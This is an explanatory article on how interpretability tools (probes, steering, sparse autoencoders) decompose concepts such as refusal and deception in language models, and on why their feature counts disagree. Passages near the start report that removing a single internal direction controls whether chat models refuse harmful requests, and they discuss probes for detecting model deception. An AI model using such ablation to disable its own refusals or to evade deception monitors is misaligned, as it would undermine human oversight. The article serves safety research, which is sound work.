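# How the Choice of Decomposition Method Affects Whether a Concept Looks Like One Thing Inside a Language Model

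## What would it mean for a concept to be one thing inside a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs, using the numbers inside the network as well as the text it produces. A recurring question in the field is whether a language model represents a concept such as deception, harm or refusal as one internal thing or as several. To investigate, researchers break the model's internal state into parts using small classifiers, learned dictionaries or averages over contrasting prompts, but these tools often give conflicting results. This matters because people hope to use them to detect deception in a model, or to turn a behaviour up or down.

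Refusal, a chat model's habit of declining certain requests, is the best-known case. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction in the model's internal space that controls whether it refuses harmful requests. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several independent directions that control refusal, and whole regions in which every direction does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that many of these directions were quite different from one another.

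None of these teams seems to have measured anything incorrectly. Showing that one direction is enough to control refusal doesn't show that it is the only one that would work, and neither result would determine how similar the directions for different refusals must be. The word "one" has more than one meaning here, and defining each precisely takes some technical setup.

### Activations, layers and directions

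A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, and updates that list in a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, written *h* below. The layers update the lists using attention, which moves information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token's list separately.

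Each component adds its output to the list rather than overwriting it. The activation at a given layer therefore equals the token's starting values plus everything that attention and MLP components have written so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because outputs accumulate, information about a concept can enter at one layer and persist through later ones while other components add to the stream.

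A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. If activations from deceptive text tend to lie further along some arrow than those from honest text, that arrow is a candidate for the model's representation of deception. The dot product *h·v* measures how far an activation *h* lies along an arrow *v* of length one. The cosine measures how closely two arrows align. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two arrows picked at random nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 is much higher than chance would produce but still well below 1.

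The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a concept corresponds to a direction of this kind. The projection of an activation onto the direction then gives the strength of the concept, and adding the direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour to match. In the strong version this holds for all concepts, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

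where each φ is a direction and each α its strength on the current input. In the weak version it holds only for some concepts. Barez and colleagues find a good deal of support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including representations spread over curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces. A concept of that sort could be a single structure and still look like several things to a tool that fits only straight arrows.

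### Reading a direction and changing it

The standard tool for reading a concept from a model's activations is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a label such as honest or deceptive. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, *w·h + b*, and gives the label "deceptive" when the sum exceeds a threshold. To build one, a researcher collects labelled examples, records the model's activations on them and fits the weights *w*, which form a direction. A simpler method, difference in means, finds a direction by subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Nonlinear probes process the activations further before predicting a label, so their boundaries between labels can be curved.

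A probe that scores well shows that the information is present. It does not show that the model uses it: later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may have found something that merely correlates with the label. To test for use, researchers intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation as the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Removal deletes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction *r* of length one:

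h′ = h − (h·r)r

Removing the direction *r* sets the activation's projection onto *r* to zero and leaves everything at right angles to *r* unchanged. If the behaviour changes, the direction influences it. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour is harder to interpret, because the same information may survive elsewhere in the activation or reach the output by another path.

The evidence suggests that the direction that best reads a concept (probing) is usually not the one that best changes it (steering). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two over a continuous family of directions, with the side effects of steering held equal. The best directions for probing and steering differed in all six combinations of model and concept at the main layer. In a wider sweep over layers, for truthfulness and sentiment, they differed in 59 of 60 combinations.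 A concept's "direction" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify what it is used for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher training a probe supplies the concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels. An SAE is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models encode more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things. If only a few concepts are present at a time, a large dictionary might still separate them.

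The encoder turns an activation into a list *z* of dictionary strengths, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation *ĥ*:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz

*W*, *b* and *D* are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list *z* is usually several times as long as *h*. Each column of *D* is a direction, so *ĥ* is a weighted sum of directions, just as the strong linear representation hypothesis would have it. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

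‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every active entry and is weighted by λ. Designers usually fix each column of *D* at length one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without making *z* any sparser, by shrinking all of *z* and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries of *z*, which limits the number of active entries directly. Barez and colleagues mention common values of *k* from 32 to 150.

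Researchers call each dictionary entry, with its direction and its pattern of activity, a feature. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, only for structures that also influence the model's behaviour. The training objective does not ensure that features have this influence, and it does not refer to concepts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that several different dictionaries can reach a similar loss, so a low loss does not establish that the features match the concepts a researcher has in mind. The researcher also chooses the dictionary size, and a broad feature in a small dictionary can be replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, an effect called feature splitting.

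### Four kinds of unity

At least four separate findings can each support the claim that a concept is one thing inside a model. The names below are for convenience and are not established terms.

*Unity by count* means that the tool assigns the concept one feature. For deception, a single dictionary entry that is active on every kind of deceptive text and inactive on honest text would support unity. Several entries that each cover only some kinds of deception would count against it, as would a single entry that is inactive on a whole class of deceptions.

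*Unity by direction* means that directions found from different cases nearly coincide. For example, a researcher can compute one direction from lies and another from misleading omissions, then take the cosine between them. A value near 1 is evidence for unity and a low value is evidence against it, provided that the same method produced both directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models resolve conflicting instructions, applies three standard linear methods to the same classification. At their best layers, the methods reach accuracies of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92, averaged over the two classes, but the average cosines between their directions, ignoring sign, are 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. Because all three methods were separating the same two classes, the low cosines cannot show that there were three concepts.

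Such gaps arise because difference in means points from one average to the other, whereas a classifier can gain accuracy by tilting away from noisy dimensions. Small samples also add error. Comparing directions from two random halves of the same cases shows how high a cosine to expect when there is no real difference. Joad and colleagues ran a check of this sort by drawing independent sets of prompts within a category when they had enough data.

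*Unity by transfer* means that a detector trained on some cases of a concept works on the others. Deception passes this test if a probe trained only on lies detects omissions about as well as a probe trained on omissions. A marked drop counts against unity. Researchers often report the result as AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using a probe to raise alarms also requires a threshold, which can be in the wrong place even when the probe ranks cases well. A probe may also transfer well because it has picked up some incidental trait that the lies and omissions share, such as a nervous tone.

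*Unity under intervention* means that adding or removing one component changes the behaviour in all cases of the concept. Suppose removing a direction stops a model from lying. That would be evidence that deception is unified in this sense if the model also stopped misleading by omission, and evidence against it if the omissions continued. In Joshi and colleagues' example of refusal, a successful intervention supports the claim that changing the component changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the component is *the* refusal mechanism, because other components might pass the same test.

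Arditi and colleagues found unity under intervention for refusals of harmful requests, while Joad and colleagues found a lack of unity by direction across a much broader set of refusals. Both findings can be true of the same model, which resolves much of the refusal puzzle. Mismatches between an observation and the claim based on it seem to be common, though. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims and judged that roughly half can be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not consider the underlying findings unreliable.

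### A worked example: lies and omissions

An invented example with two-number activations illustrates the differences. Honest statements have the activation (0, 0). Outright lies shift it to (1, 0.2), and misleading omissions shift it to (0.2, 1).

Both shifts have length 1.02. Their dot product is 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so their cosine is 0.4 / 1.04 = 0.38, an angle of about 67 degrees. Deception is therefore two things here if we count by direction.

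A probe trained on lies alone has its direction along (1, 0.2) and its threshold at half the shift. Omissions fall short of the threshold, so the probe labels them honest. A probe trained on both lies and omissions has its direction along (1, 1) and detects both.

| Probe trained on | Score of honest text | Score of lies | Score of omissions | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 0 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.51 | Misses omissions |
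| Omissions | 0 | 0.39 | 1.02 | 0.51 | Misses lies |
| Both | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.42 | Catches both |

At these thresholds, deception counts as two things if we test whether the lies probe transfers to omissions, but as one thing if we test whether a jointly trained probe detects both. The transfer result depends heavily on the threshold. The lies probe still scores omissions (0.39) above honest text (0), so its AUROC on omissions is 1, and a threshold of 0.2 would catch all the lies and omissions.

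Real activations vary, so lowering the threshold also produces more false alarms. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 0.2. The lies probe then has an AUROC of 0.92 on omissions, which suggests good transfer, but at the threshold of 0.51 it catches only 28 per cent of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 lets it catch 83 per cent, but false alarms on honest text rise from under 1 per cent to 16 per cent. The joint probe catches 98 per cent of both lies and omissions with under 2 per cent false alarms.

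The joint probe's success shows that one detector can cover the cases of deception, but it is weak evidence that those cases have anything in common inside the model. Two unrelated shifts of the same length, at right angles to each other, would also have a joint probe, and both would score 0.72 on it instead of 0.85. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually be found even for an arbitrary combination such as "deceptive or about gardening".

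Deleting the lies direction leaves 92 per cent of the omission shift in place. Deleting the joint direction (1, 1) moves lies to (0.4, −0.4) and omissions to (−0.4, 0.4), which are on opposite sides of the honest point and more than half as far from it as before. Whether the model would then stop deceiving depends on how its later layers use these values, so the geometry alone is not enough to determine whether deception behaves as one thing under intervention.

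The count depends on the dictionary's size. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, an SAE with room for only one feature would do best with the direction (1, 1). It would reconstruct both lies and omissions as (0.6, 0.6), with an error of 0.57 for each. An SAE with room for two features could give each kind its own direction and reconstruct both exactly.

### The human category and the model's representation

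All of these tests start from examples that somebody has sorted into deceptive and honest. Whether that human category is coherent is a separate question from whether the concept is one thing inside the model, but the two are easily confused. The word "jade", for example, covers two different minerals. An instrument that separated them would be working properly, and we would learn more about the word than about the instrument from its result.

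Refusal raises the same worry. The categories that Joad and colleagues studied include requests for harmful content, questions too incomplete to answer, requests that presuppose a human body, and harmless requests that a model turns down by mistake. People decline things for such different reasons that "refusal" may not name a single concept, even apart from models. Finding distinct directions for these cases would therefore not show that a model splits up a single concept, since the directions might reflect real differences between the cases.

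People may see a category as coherent while a model handles its cases through separate mechanisms, or a model may use one internal component for things that people keep apart. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts, and they do not require humans to have a name for it.

Keeping the two questions apart depends partly on the data. Joshi and colleagues observe that testing whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic requires examples in which one changes while the other stays fixed. Likewise, if every lie in a dataset concerns crime and every omission concerns money, separate directions for lies and omissions may reflect only the difference in topic. Researchers can address this by deciding in advance what counts as deception, then varying its kind while keeping the subject matter the same. The honest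 examples need the same control. For most of their categories, Joad and colleagues used one shared pool of benign prompts, so any difference between two directions had to come from the prompts that called for refusal.

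## How does the size of a sparse autoencoder change the number of features a concept gets?

An SAE with room for one feature merged the invented lies and omissions, while an SAE with room for two separated them. Trained SAEs behave similarly on a much larger scale. Bricken and colleagues, who first described feature splitting in 2023, found a feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger SAE had three features instead: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII characters, the ordinary characters of typed English.

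Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recount this example and train eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. The average feature is much narrower in the largest SAE than in the smallest. The smallest has about 35 features active on an average token, so its average feature is active on 4.6 per cent of tokens. The largest has about 44 active, so its average feature is active on 0.045 per cent. Some broad features may survive in the largest dictionary, but with so few features active at once, most must be narrow.

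### Why splitting lowers the loss

Letters and digits in base64 text produce somewhat different activations. A single base64 feature has to use one direction for both, which leaves some error on each. Separate features for letters and digits reduce that error, and each can include what all base64 text has in common, so still only one needs to be active at a time.

The same incentive exists when there is nothing meaningful to separate. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied artificial activations drawn from two round clouds of points, which two features would describe correctly. A randomly initialised SAE with enough features could still reach a lower loss than the ideal two-feature SAE. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that in a 100-dimensional space, a randomly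 constructed dictionary of 1,000 features beat the best dictionary of two. With so many directions available, some probably match the random scatter of points within each cloud.

Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Small. One attribute in their task, the order of two names in a sentence, has only two values, but their SAEs split it into ten or more features, each active on a small set of examples with no clear meaning in common. Retraining with other random seeds and other data produced similar features more often than chance would, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the result.

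We also can't infer much from splitting about whether the model has a general concept with subtypes. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". A model could represent base64 in general, as well as base64 letters and digits specifically, and a large SAE would still tend to split base64 into several features.

### Shapes and colours

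A larger dictionary can also combine features that a smaller one keeps apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose each has its own direction of length one, and all six directions are at right angles. A blue square then has the activation

h = blue + square

A dictionary with one feature for each colour and each shape rebuilds this exactly, using two features at strength 1. A dictionary with one feature for each of the nine combinations needs only the "blue square" feature. If that feature's direction must also have length one, its strength is √2, or about 1.41.

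| Dictionary | Total features | Active on a blue square | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty, before λ | Features for blue things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 3 |

The nine-feature dictionary has a penalty 29 per cent lower than the six-feature dictionary and is no less accurate. In an SAE that keeps only the *k* largest entries, the nine-feature dictionary has an advantage when *k* = 1, because the six-feature dictionary can then rebuild the colour or the shape but not both. When *k* = 2, both dictionaries rebuild the colour and shape exactly.

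The network has not changed, and nothing in the data links blue with squares. But blue now has three features instead of one, and none of them stands for blue alone. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be either 20 features, one for each colour and each shape, or 100, one for each combination.

Unity by direction is misleading here too. "Blue square" and "blue circle" contain the same blue component, but the cosine between them is only 0.5. A researcher who compared them might conclude that the network represents blue differently in squares and circles.

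### Comparing dictionaries by stitching

To find out what larger SAEs learn in practice, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call SAE stitching. If inserting a feature lowers the reconstruction error, the feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel feature. If inserting it raises the error, the combined SAE represents the same information twice. They call this a reconstruction feature, and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding it alongside them.

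Testing every combination would take too long, so they compared the features' decoder directions instead. For each feature in the larger SAE, they found the highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller one. They classed the feature as novel if this value was below 0.7 and as a reconstruction feature if it was above. For a pair of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the best threshold was 0.4, so the threshold has to be set separately for each model.

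Compared with the 768-feature SAE, the 1,536-feature SAE had 657 novel features. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent. The other 879 features represented information that the smaller SAE had represented with at most 768. At this scale, then, most of the additional features captured information that the smaller SAE had missed, and fewer went to splitting up what it already represented.

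Even SAEs of the same size can differ through chance in training. Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of features in same-size SAEs had a counterpart above the threshold, compared with 57 per cent for the step from 768 to 1,536. Chance therefore accounts for only a small share of the features without a counterpart at that step.

Some reconstruction features closely matched several features in the smaller SAE. A "blue square" feature, for example, would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", just above the threshold. Leask and colleagues take these multiple matches as a sign that larger SAEs combine features as well as split them.

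### Taking features apart with meta-SAEs

If large SAEs combine simpler features, we should be able to recover those simpler features. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE that learns to rebuild the feature directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. They trained one with 2,304 entries on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, and it rebuilt each direction from an average of four entries.

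The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether the descriptions of these parts were informative, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick out the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

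The meta-SAE's entries also resembled features that ordinary SAEs of similar size had learned directly from GPT-2. Replacing the entries with the closest of these features and retraining the meta-SAE's encoder made its reconstructions only slightly worse. This is fairly strong evidence that many features in the large SAE are combinations of features found in smaller ones.

The meta-SAE's split of the Einstein feature isn't evidence that the resulting parts are basic. The meta-SAE accounts for only 55 per cent of the variance in the SAE's feature directions, so the list of parts for Einstein leaves out a good deal. A meta-SAE with a larger dictionary might also split "scientists" again.

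### What a rising count can mean

A larger SAE splits features, combines them and adds new ones, and each of these changes can raise the number of features a concept gets. Suppose a small SAE has one feature for deception and a large SAE has five. The large SAE may have split deceptive text into subtypes, combined deception with topics (such as "deception about money" and "deception about health"), or added features for kinds of deception that the small SAE had no features for. Leask and colleagues cite an example of added features, in which a larger SAE had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

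Only some of these cases would suggest that the model itself divides the concept, and we can't tell them apart from the number of features alone. Stitching helps identify additions. To distinguish a split from a combination, we need to check which inputs activate each feature and whether its direction matches several smaller features.

Some of the growth in feature counts clearly comes from the decomposition method, not the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that learn to reproduce what MLP components compute, with VPD, a method that decomposes a model's weights. When dictionary size increased from 4,000 to 32,000, the number of transcoder features in use rose roughly in proportion, and the paper attributes the rise to splitting, based on a follow-up check. VPD settled at 6,500 to 7,000 components however many were available.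 These totals cover the whole model, so they don't show how many components any one concept would get.

The sparsity setting also affects the number of features, but the evidence is mixed on whether more sparsity raises or lowers it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained SAEs on small networks that solve an artificial task with a limited number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the feature count levelled off under a strong enough sparsity penalty but kept rising under a weak one. In the shapes-and-colours example, however, the penalty favours nine features over six, and experiments on a real language model, described below, also found more splitting in sparser SAEs. A feature count that levels off in a toy task therefore does not reliably show which sparsity setting gives the right number of features for a language model.

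### Feature absorption

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs, which makes it easy to distinguish feature splitting from feature absorption. In splitting, one broad feature is replaced by several narrower ones that activate on smaller sets of inputs with little overlap. In absorption, the broad feature remains but no longer activates on some of its inputs, and narrower features activate on them instead.

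Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered the effect by studying the first letter of a word, a concept with an unambiguous right answer. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activations on the word to be spelled. They then compared published SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features against a linear probe on these activations.

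One of the smaller SAEs, at layer 3, had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a detector's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The feature was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it.

Another feature, active on variants of the word "short", had absorbed the missing "starts with S" information for that word. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Chanin and colleagues then removed features one at a time and measured the model's preference for the correct letter over the others. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest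 effect. When they deleted the probe's direction from that feature before removing it, the removal no longer had a significant effect.

#### Why absorption happens

Sparsity makes this arrangement cheaper. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the SAE can build the letter into the "short" feature and leave the general feature off. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of an S direction and a "short" direction, at right angles and each of length one:

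| Word | Without absorption | Penalty | With absorption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | "starts with S" at 1 | 1 | "starts with S" at 1 | 1 |
| "short" | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 | "short" at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions rebuild both activations exactly. The gain in sparsity is the same for "short" as for a blue square. But "sun" has no feature of its own in this example, so the general feature is still needed to represent it. In the colour example, every blue thing has a combined feature, so the feature for blue disappears.

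Chanin and colleagues proved that, for a simple family of SAEs and concept directions at right angles, absorption lowers the penalty whenever one concept always implies another. In their example, a general concept is present in 25 per cent of inputs and a specific one in 5 per cent, always together with the general one. The average penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. Their proof lets the absorbing feature's direction grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, the average penalty with absorption is 0.27, so absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less.

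They also trained SAEs with room for exactly four features on artificial data with four known directions. When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared, so it doesn't require an oversized dictionary. It doesn't require a perfect hierarchy either. When the specific concept occurred with the general one 95 per cent of the time, the general feature stayed active on the shared cases, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

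#### How common it is, and what it does to the count

Chanin and colleagues counted the features for a letter by training probes that could use only a few SAE features and checking whether allowing one more raised F1 by over 0.03. By this test, the letter L had split in one SAE into a feature for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Such splits were more common in sparser SAEs. They are fairly harmless, because a researcher can find both features and use them together.

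Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if all the main features for a letter were silent, a linear probe still identified the letter correctly, and removing one other feature, aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect than removing any other. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their criteria probably understate it, since they exclude partial absorption and cases that several features share. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another token.

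Absorption may be linked to width because a larger dictionary has room for more features for individual words, each of which can absorb the word's first letter. Absorption means that a count of features can also make a concept look more unified than it is. The "starts with S" feature looks like one feature for one concept, and a researcher who reads only the examples that activate it most strongly will see nothing wrong. But it doesn't meet the stricter standard of being active on every word that starts with S.

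A smaller dictionary doesn't solve the problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an effect called hedging, in which an SAE with too few features merges concepts that tend to occur together. A single feature in a small SAE could therefore blend two concepts that the model represents separately. Newer training methods, such as *C²R* (2026), are designed to reduce these distortions for a given dictionary size. *C²R* penalises inconsistency across samples to limit splitting and absorption.

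For some concepts, no dictionary size would produce a single feature that matches the concept exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove that a feature in a standard ReLU SAE can be active on all of a concept's cases and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates those cases from all other inputs. If other inputs lie between the cases, either the concept needs several features or no feature matches it exactly.

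### Features that survive a change of size

Some features don't split as the SAE gets larger. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers. Their dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features, and each contained exactly one feature for O-type stars, a class of very hot stars. The cosine similarities between the three versions of this feature were all above 0.98.

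Other topics in the same dictionaries behaved differently. A general feature for periodicity appeared at every size, but larger SAEs added narrower ones, such as "quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars". The feature for "Luminous Blue Variables" only appeared to split. Its nearest neighbours in the largest SAE included features for the unrelated topics of Lyman Break Galaxies and Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that these features were close because the topics have similar abbreviations (LBV, LBG and LTB). Matching features by cosine similarity can therefore produce false splits, so someone has to check what the features respond to.

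Stable features were fairly common when SAEs were very sparse. With 16 features active per abstract, over 1,100 features, more than a third of the smallest dictionary, had close counterparts at all three sizes, with cosines above 0.95. The number dropped sharply when more features could be active. In the O-type stars comparison, the number of active features rose with dictionary size, from 16 to 32 to 64, so the feature remained stable through both changes.

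These SAEs were applied to text embeddings, where one list of numbers summarises a whole abstract, rather than to a model's activations at each token, so the stability may not carry over to a chat model. Still, it fits with a result from Leask and colleagues, who used the single best feature from each GPT-2 SAE to predict labels such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. Across eight datasets, the relationship between dictionary size and accuracy was complicated and differed from one dataset to the next. If every concept steadily broke up as dictionaries grew, accuracy should have fallen steadily too.

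### How splitting can hide a feature's effect

Splitting a concept among several features can also make each feature look less important. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) assesses features from the model's weights by calculating how each feature's direction would influence the next layer's attention. Suppose one feature has the direction *x* and scores *s* on this measure. If a larger SAE represents *x* as the sum of two features, α*x* and (1 − α)*x*, their scores are α*s* and (1 − α)*s*, so neither score shows the full effect.

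A threshold can turn this dilution into a disappearance. Attention converts scores into shares using exponentials, and Liu and Deng call a feature a specialist if its ten largest shares add up to more than 0.95. If a feature scores 14 against one target and 0 against 32,767 others, that target's share is 97 per cent, and the feature counts as a specialist. If the score were 7 instead, the share would be 3 per cent, and the feature would no longer count.

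Liu and Deng suggest this is one reason why only 9.75 per cent of features were specialists in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 53.82 per cent in one for Gemma 2 9B. The Llama SAE had 32,768 features, twice as many as the Gemma SAE. But they did not measure how much splitting contributed, and the two models differ in other ways. The algebra also assumes that both parts are active on the same input. When a base64 feature splits into one for letters and one for digits, each can act at full strength on its own cases. Removing one would then have a normal effect on those cases and little effect on the rest, which could make a shared mechanism look like several separate ones.

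### Safety concepts across dictionary sizes

No published study seems to have counted the features for harm, deception or refusal in SAEs of increasing size. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) comes closest. It uses a dictionary built from examples of chosen concepts to protect robot-controlling models from attacks, and it varies the dictionary's size. Increasing the dictionary from 32 to 256 entries cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 10.8 to 5.7 per cent, with most of the drop coming by 128 entries. The experiment did not count how many entries a concept such as harm received.

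The evidence on splitting and absorption comes from letters, base64, stars and toy data, but there is some reason to expect similar effects for deception. Every lie is a deception, just as every instance of "short" starts with S, so a feature for lies could absorb a more general deception feature if the model represents both. Deception is also much rarer in ordinary text than words beginning with S, so a small SAE might have no feature for it. The number of deception features could then rise from zero simply because a larger SAE had room for one.

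Testing this would require labelled examples of several kinds of deception and SAEs of increasing size, all trained on the same layer with the same sparsity. Stitching could show which of the extra features are new, and a linear probe could find examples of deception that don't activate the main features. Training two SAEs at each size would show how much the number of deception features varies by chance.

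## Is there a correct decomposition that would settle the number?

An experiment like that would give a count of deception features for each dictionary size, but we would still have to decide which count to believe. If a model's activations are built from a fixed set of parts, the right count is the one based on those parts, and better training could remove the disagreement between SAEs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case for this view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They call the parts atomic features, or atoms.

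### The uniqueness theorem

The theory starts from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. For every text *x*, the model's representation is

f(x) = Az(x)

Each column of *A* is the direction of one atom, and *z(x)* lists how strongly each atom is active on the text. There are *M* atoms, at most *K* of them are active on any one text, and no strength is negative. The directions must also differ enough that *f(x)* alone determines the strengths. The equation has no error term, so the atoms account for everything in the representation.

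According to the uniqueness theorem, any rival dictionary that also rebuilds every representation exactly must allow at least *K* features to be active at once, or at least 2*K* if it has fewer than *M* features in total. If the rival has the same size and the same limit as the atomic dictionary, the two are identical except for the order of their entries. The proofs come with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, so any doubts should be about the assumptions.

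The most important assumption is richness, which requires that every combination of *K* atoms occurs somewhere and that the strengths within each combination vary freely. The network of shapes and colours described above fails this requirement because blue and square always had a strength of exactly 1. All blue squares therefore had the same activation, and a single "blue square" feature could rebuild it. If the blue component varied continuously from 0.3 in pale squares to 1 in deep ones, the activations of blue squares would point in infinitely many directions, and no finite set of combined features, used one at a time, could rebuild them all exactly.

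Many real concepts aren't rich in this sense. For example, every lie is a deception, so no text has "lie" active without "deception", and the theorem doesn't apply to that pair. Peng and colleagues cover such hierarchies with a separate theorem, which guarantees less. They also acknowledge that readers could take a conclusion this strong as a reason to doubt the linear representation hypothesis.

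### The recovery principle

Nobody knows how many atoms a language model has, and real SAEs never rebuild activations exactly. To connect the theory to real SAEs, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. If an SAE has too few features for all the atoms but the right sparsity budget (the number of features that may be active at once), it will approximately learn the atoms most common in its training data. A larger SAE will keep those atoms and add rarer ones.

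They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and can store only a few words. A single word for "pavement-tree" would save space until the person had to describe a tree in a field, which would take a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better as long as each thing sometimes appears without the other.

The formal guarantee is fairly weak. It covers an atom only if the atom's frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. If the frequency of the *i*th most common atom is proportional to 1/*i*², the number of guaranteed atoms grows with the square root of the dictionary size, which is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096, before allowing for the constant. SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations.

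### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts. If SAEs learn common atoms first, many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-feature SAEs, 73 per cent of the features for Gemini and 69 per cent for Nemotron had a counterpart in all five larger SAEs.

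Two features count as counterparts here if their directions have a cosine of at least 0.7, which is lenient enough to match "blue" with "blue square". But the researchers also matched features by the correlation between their strengths across texts, again with a threshold of 0.7. "Blue" and "blue square" would fail that test if all nine combinations of colour and shape were equally common, because their correlation would be only 0.5. By this measure, 60 per cent of the Gemini features and 66 per cent of the Nemotron features persisted, so disguised combinations can't account for most of the result.

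Larger SAEs also had about as many broad features as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. The falling average in the GPT-2 SAEs described above is compatible with this, because adding narrow features lowers the average even if every broad feature remains.

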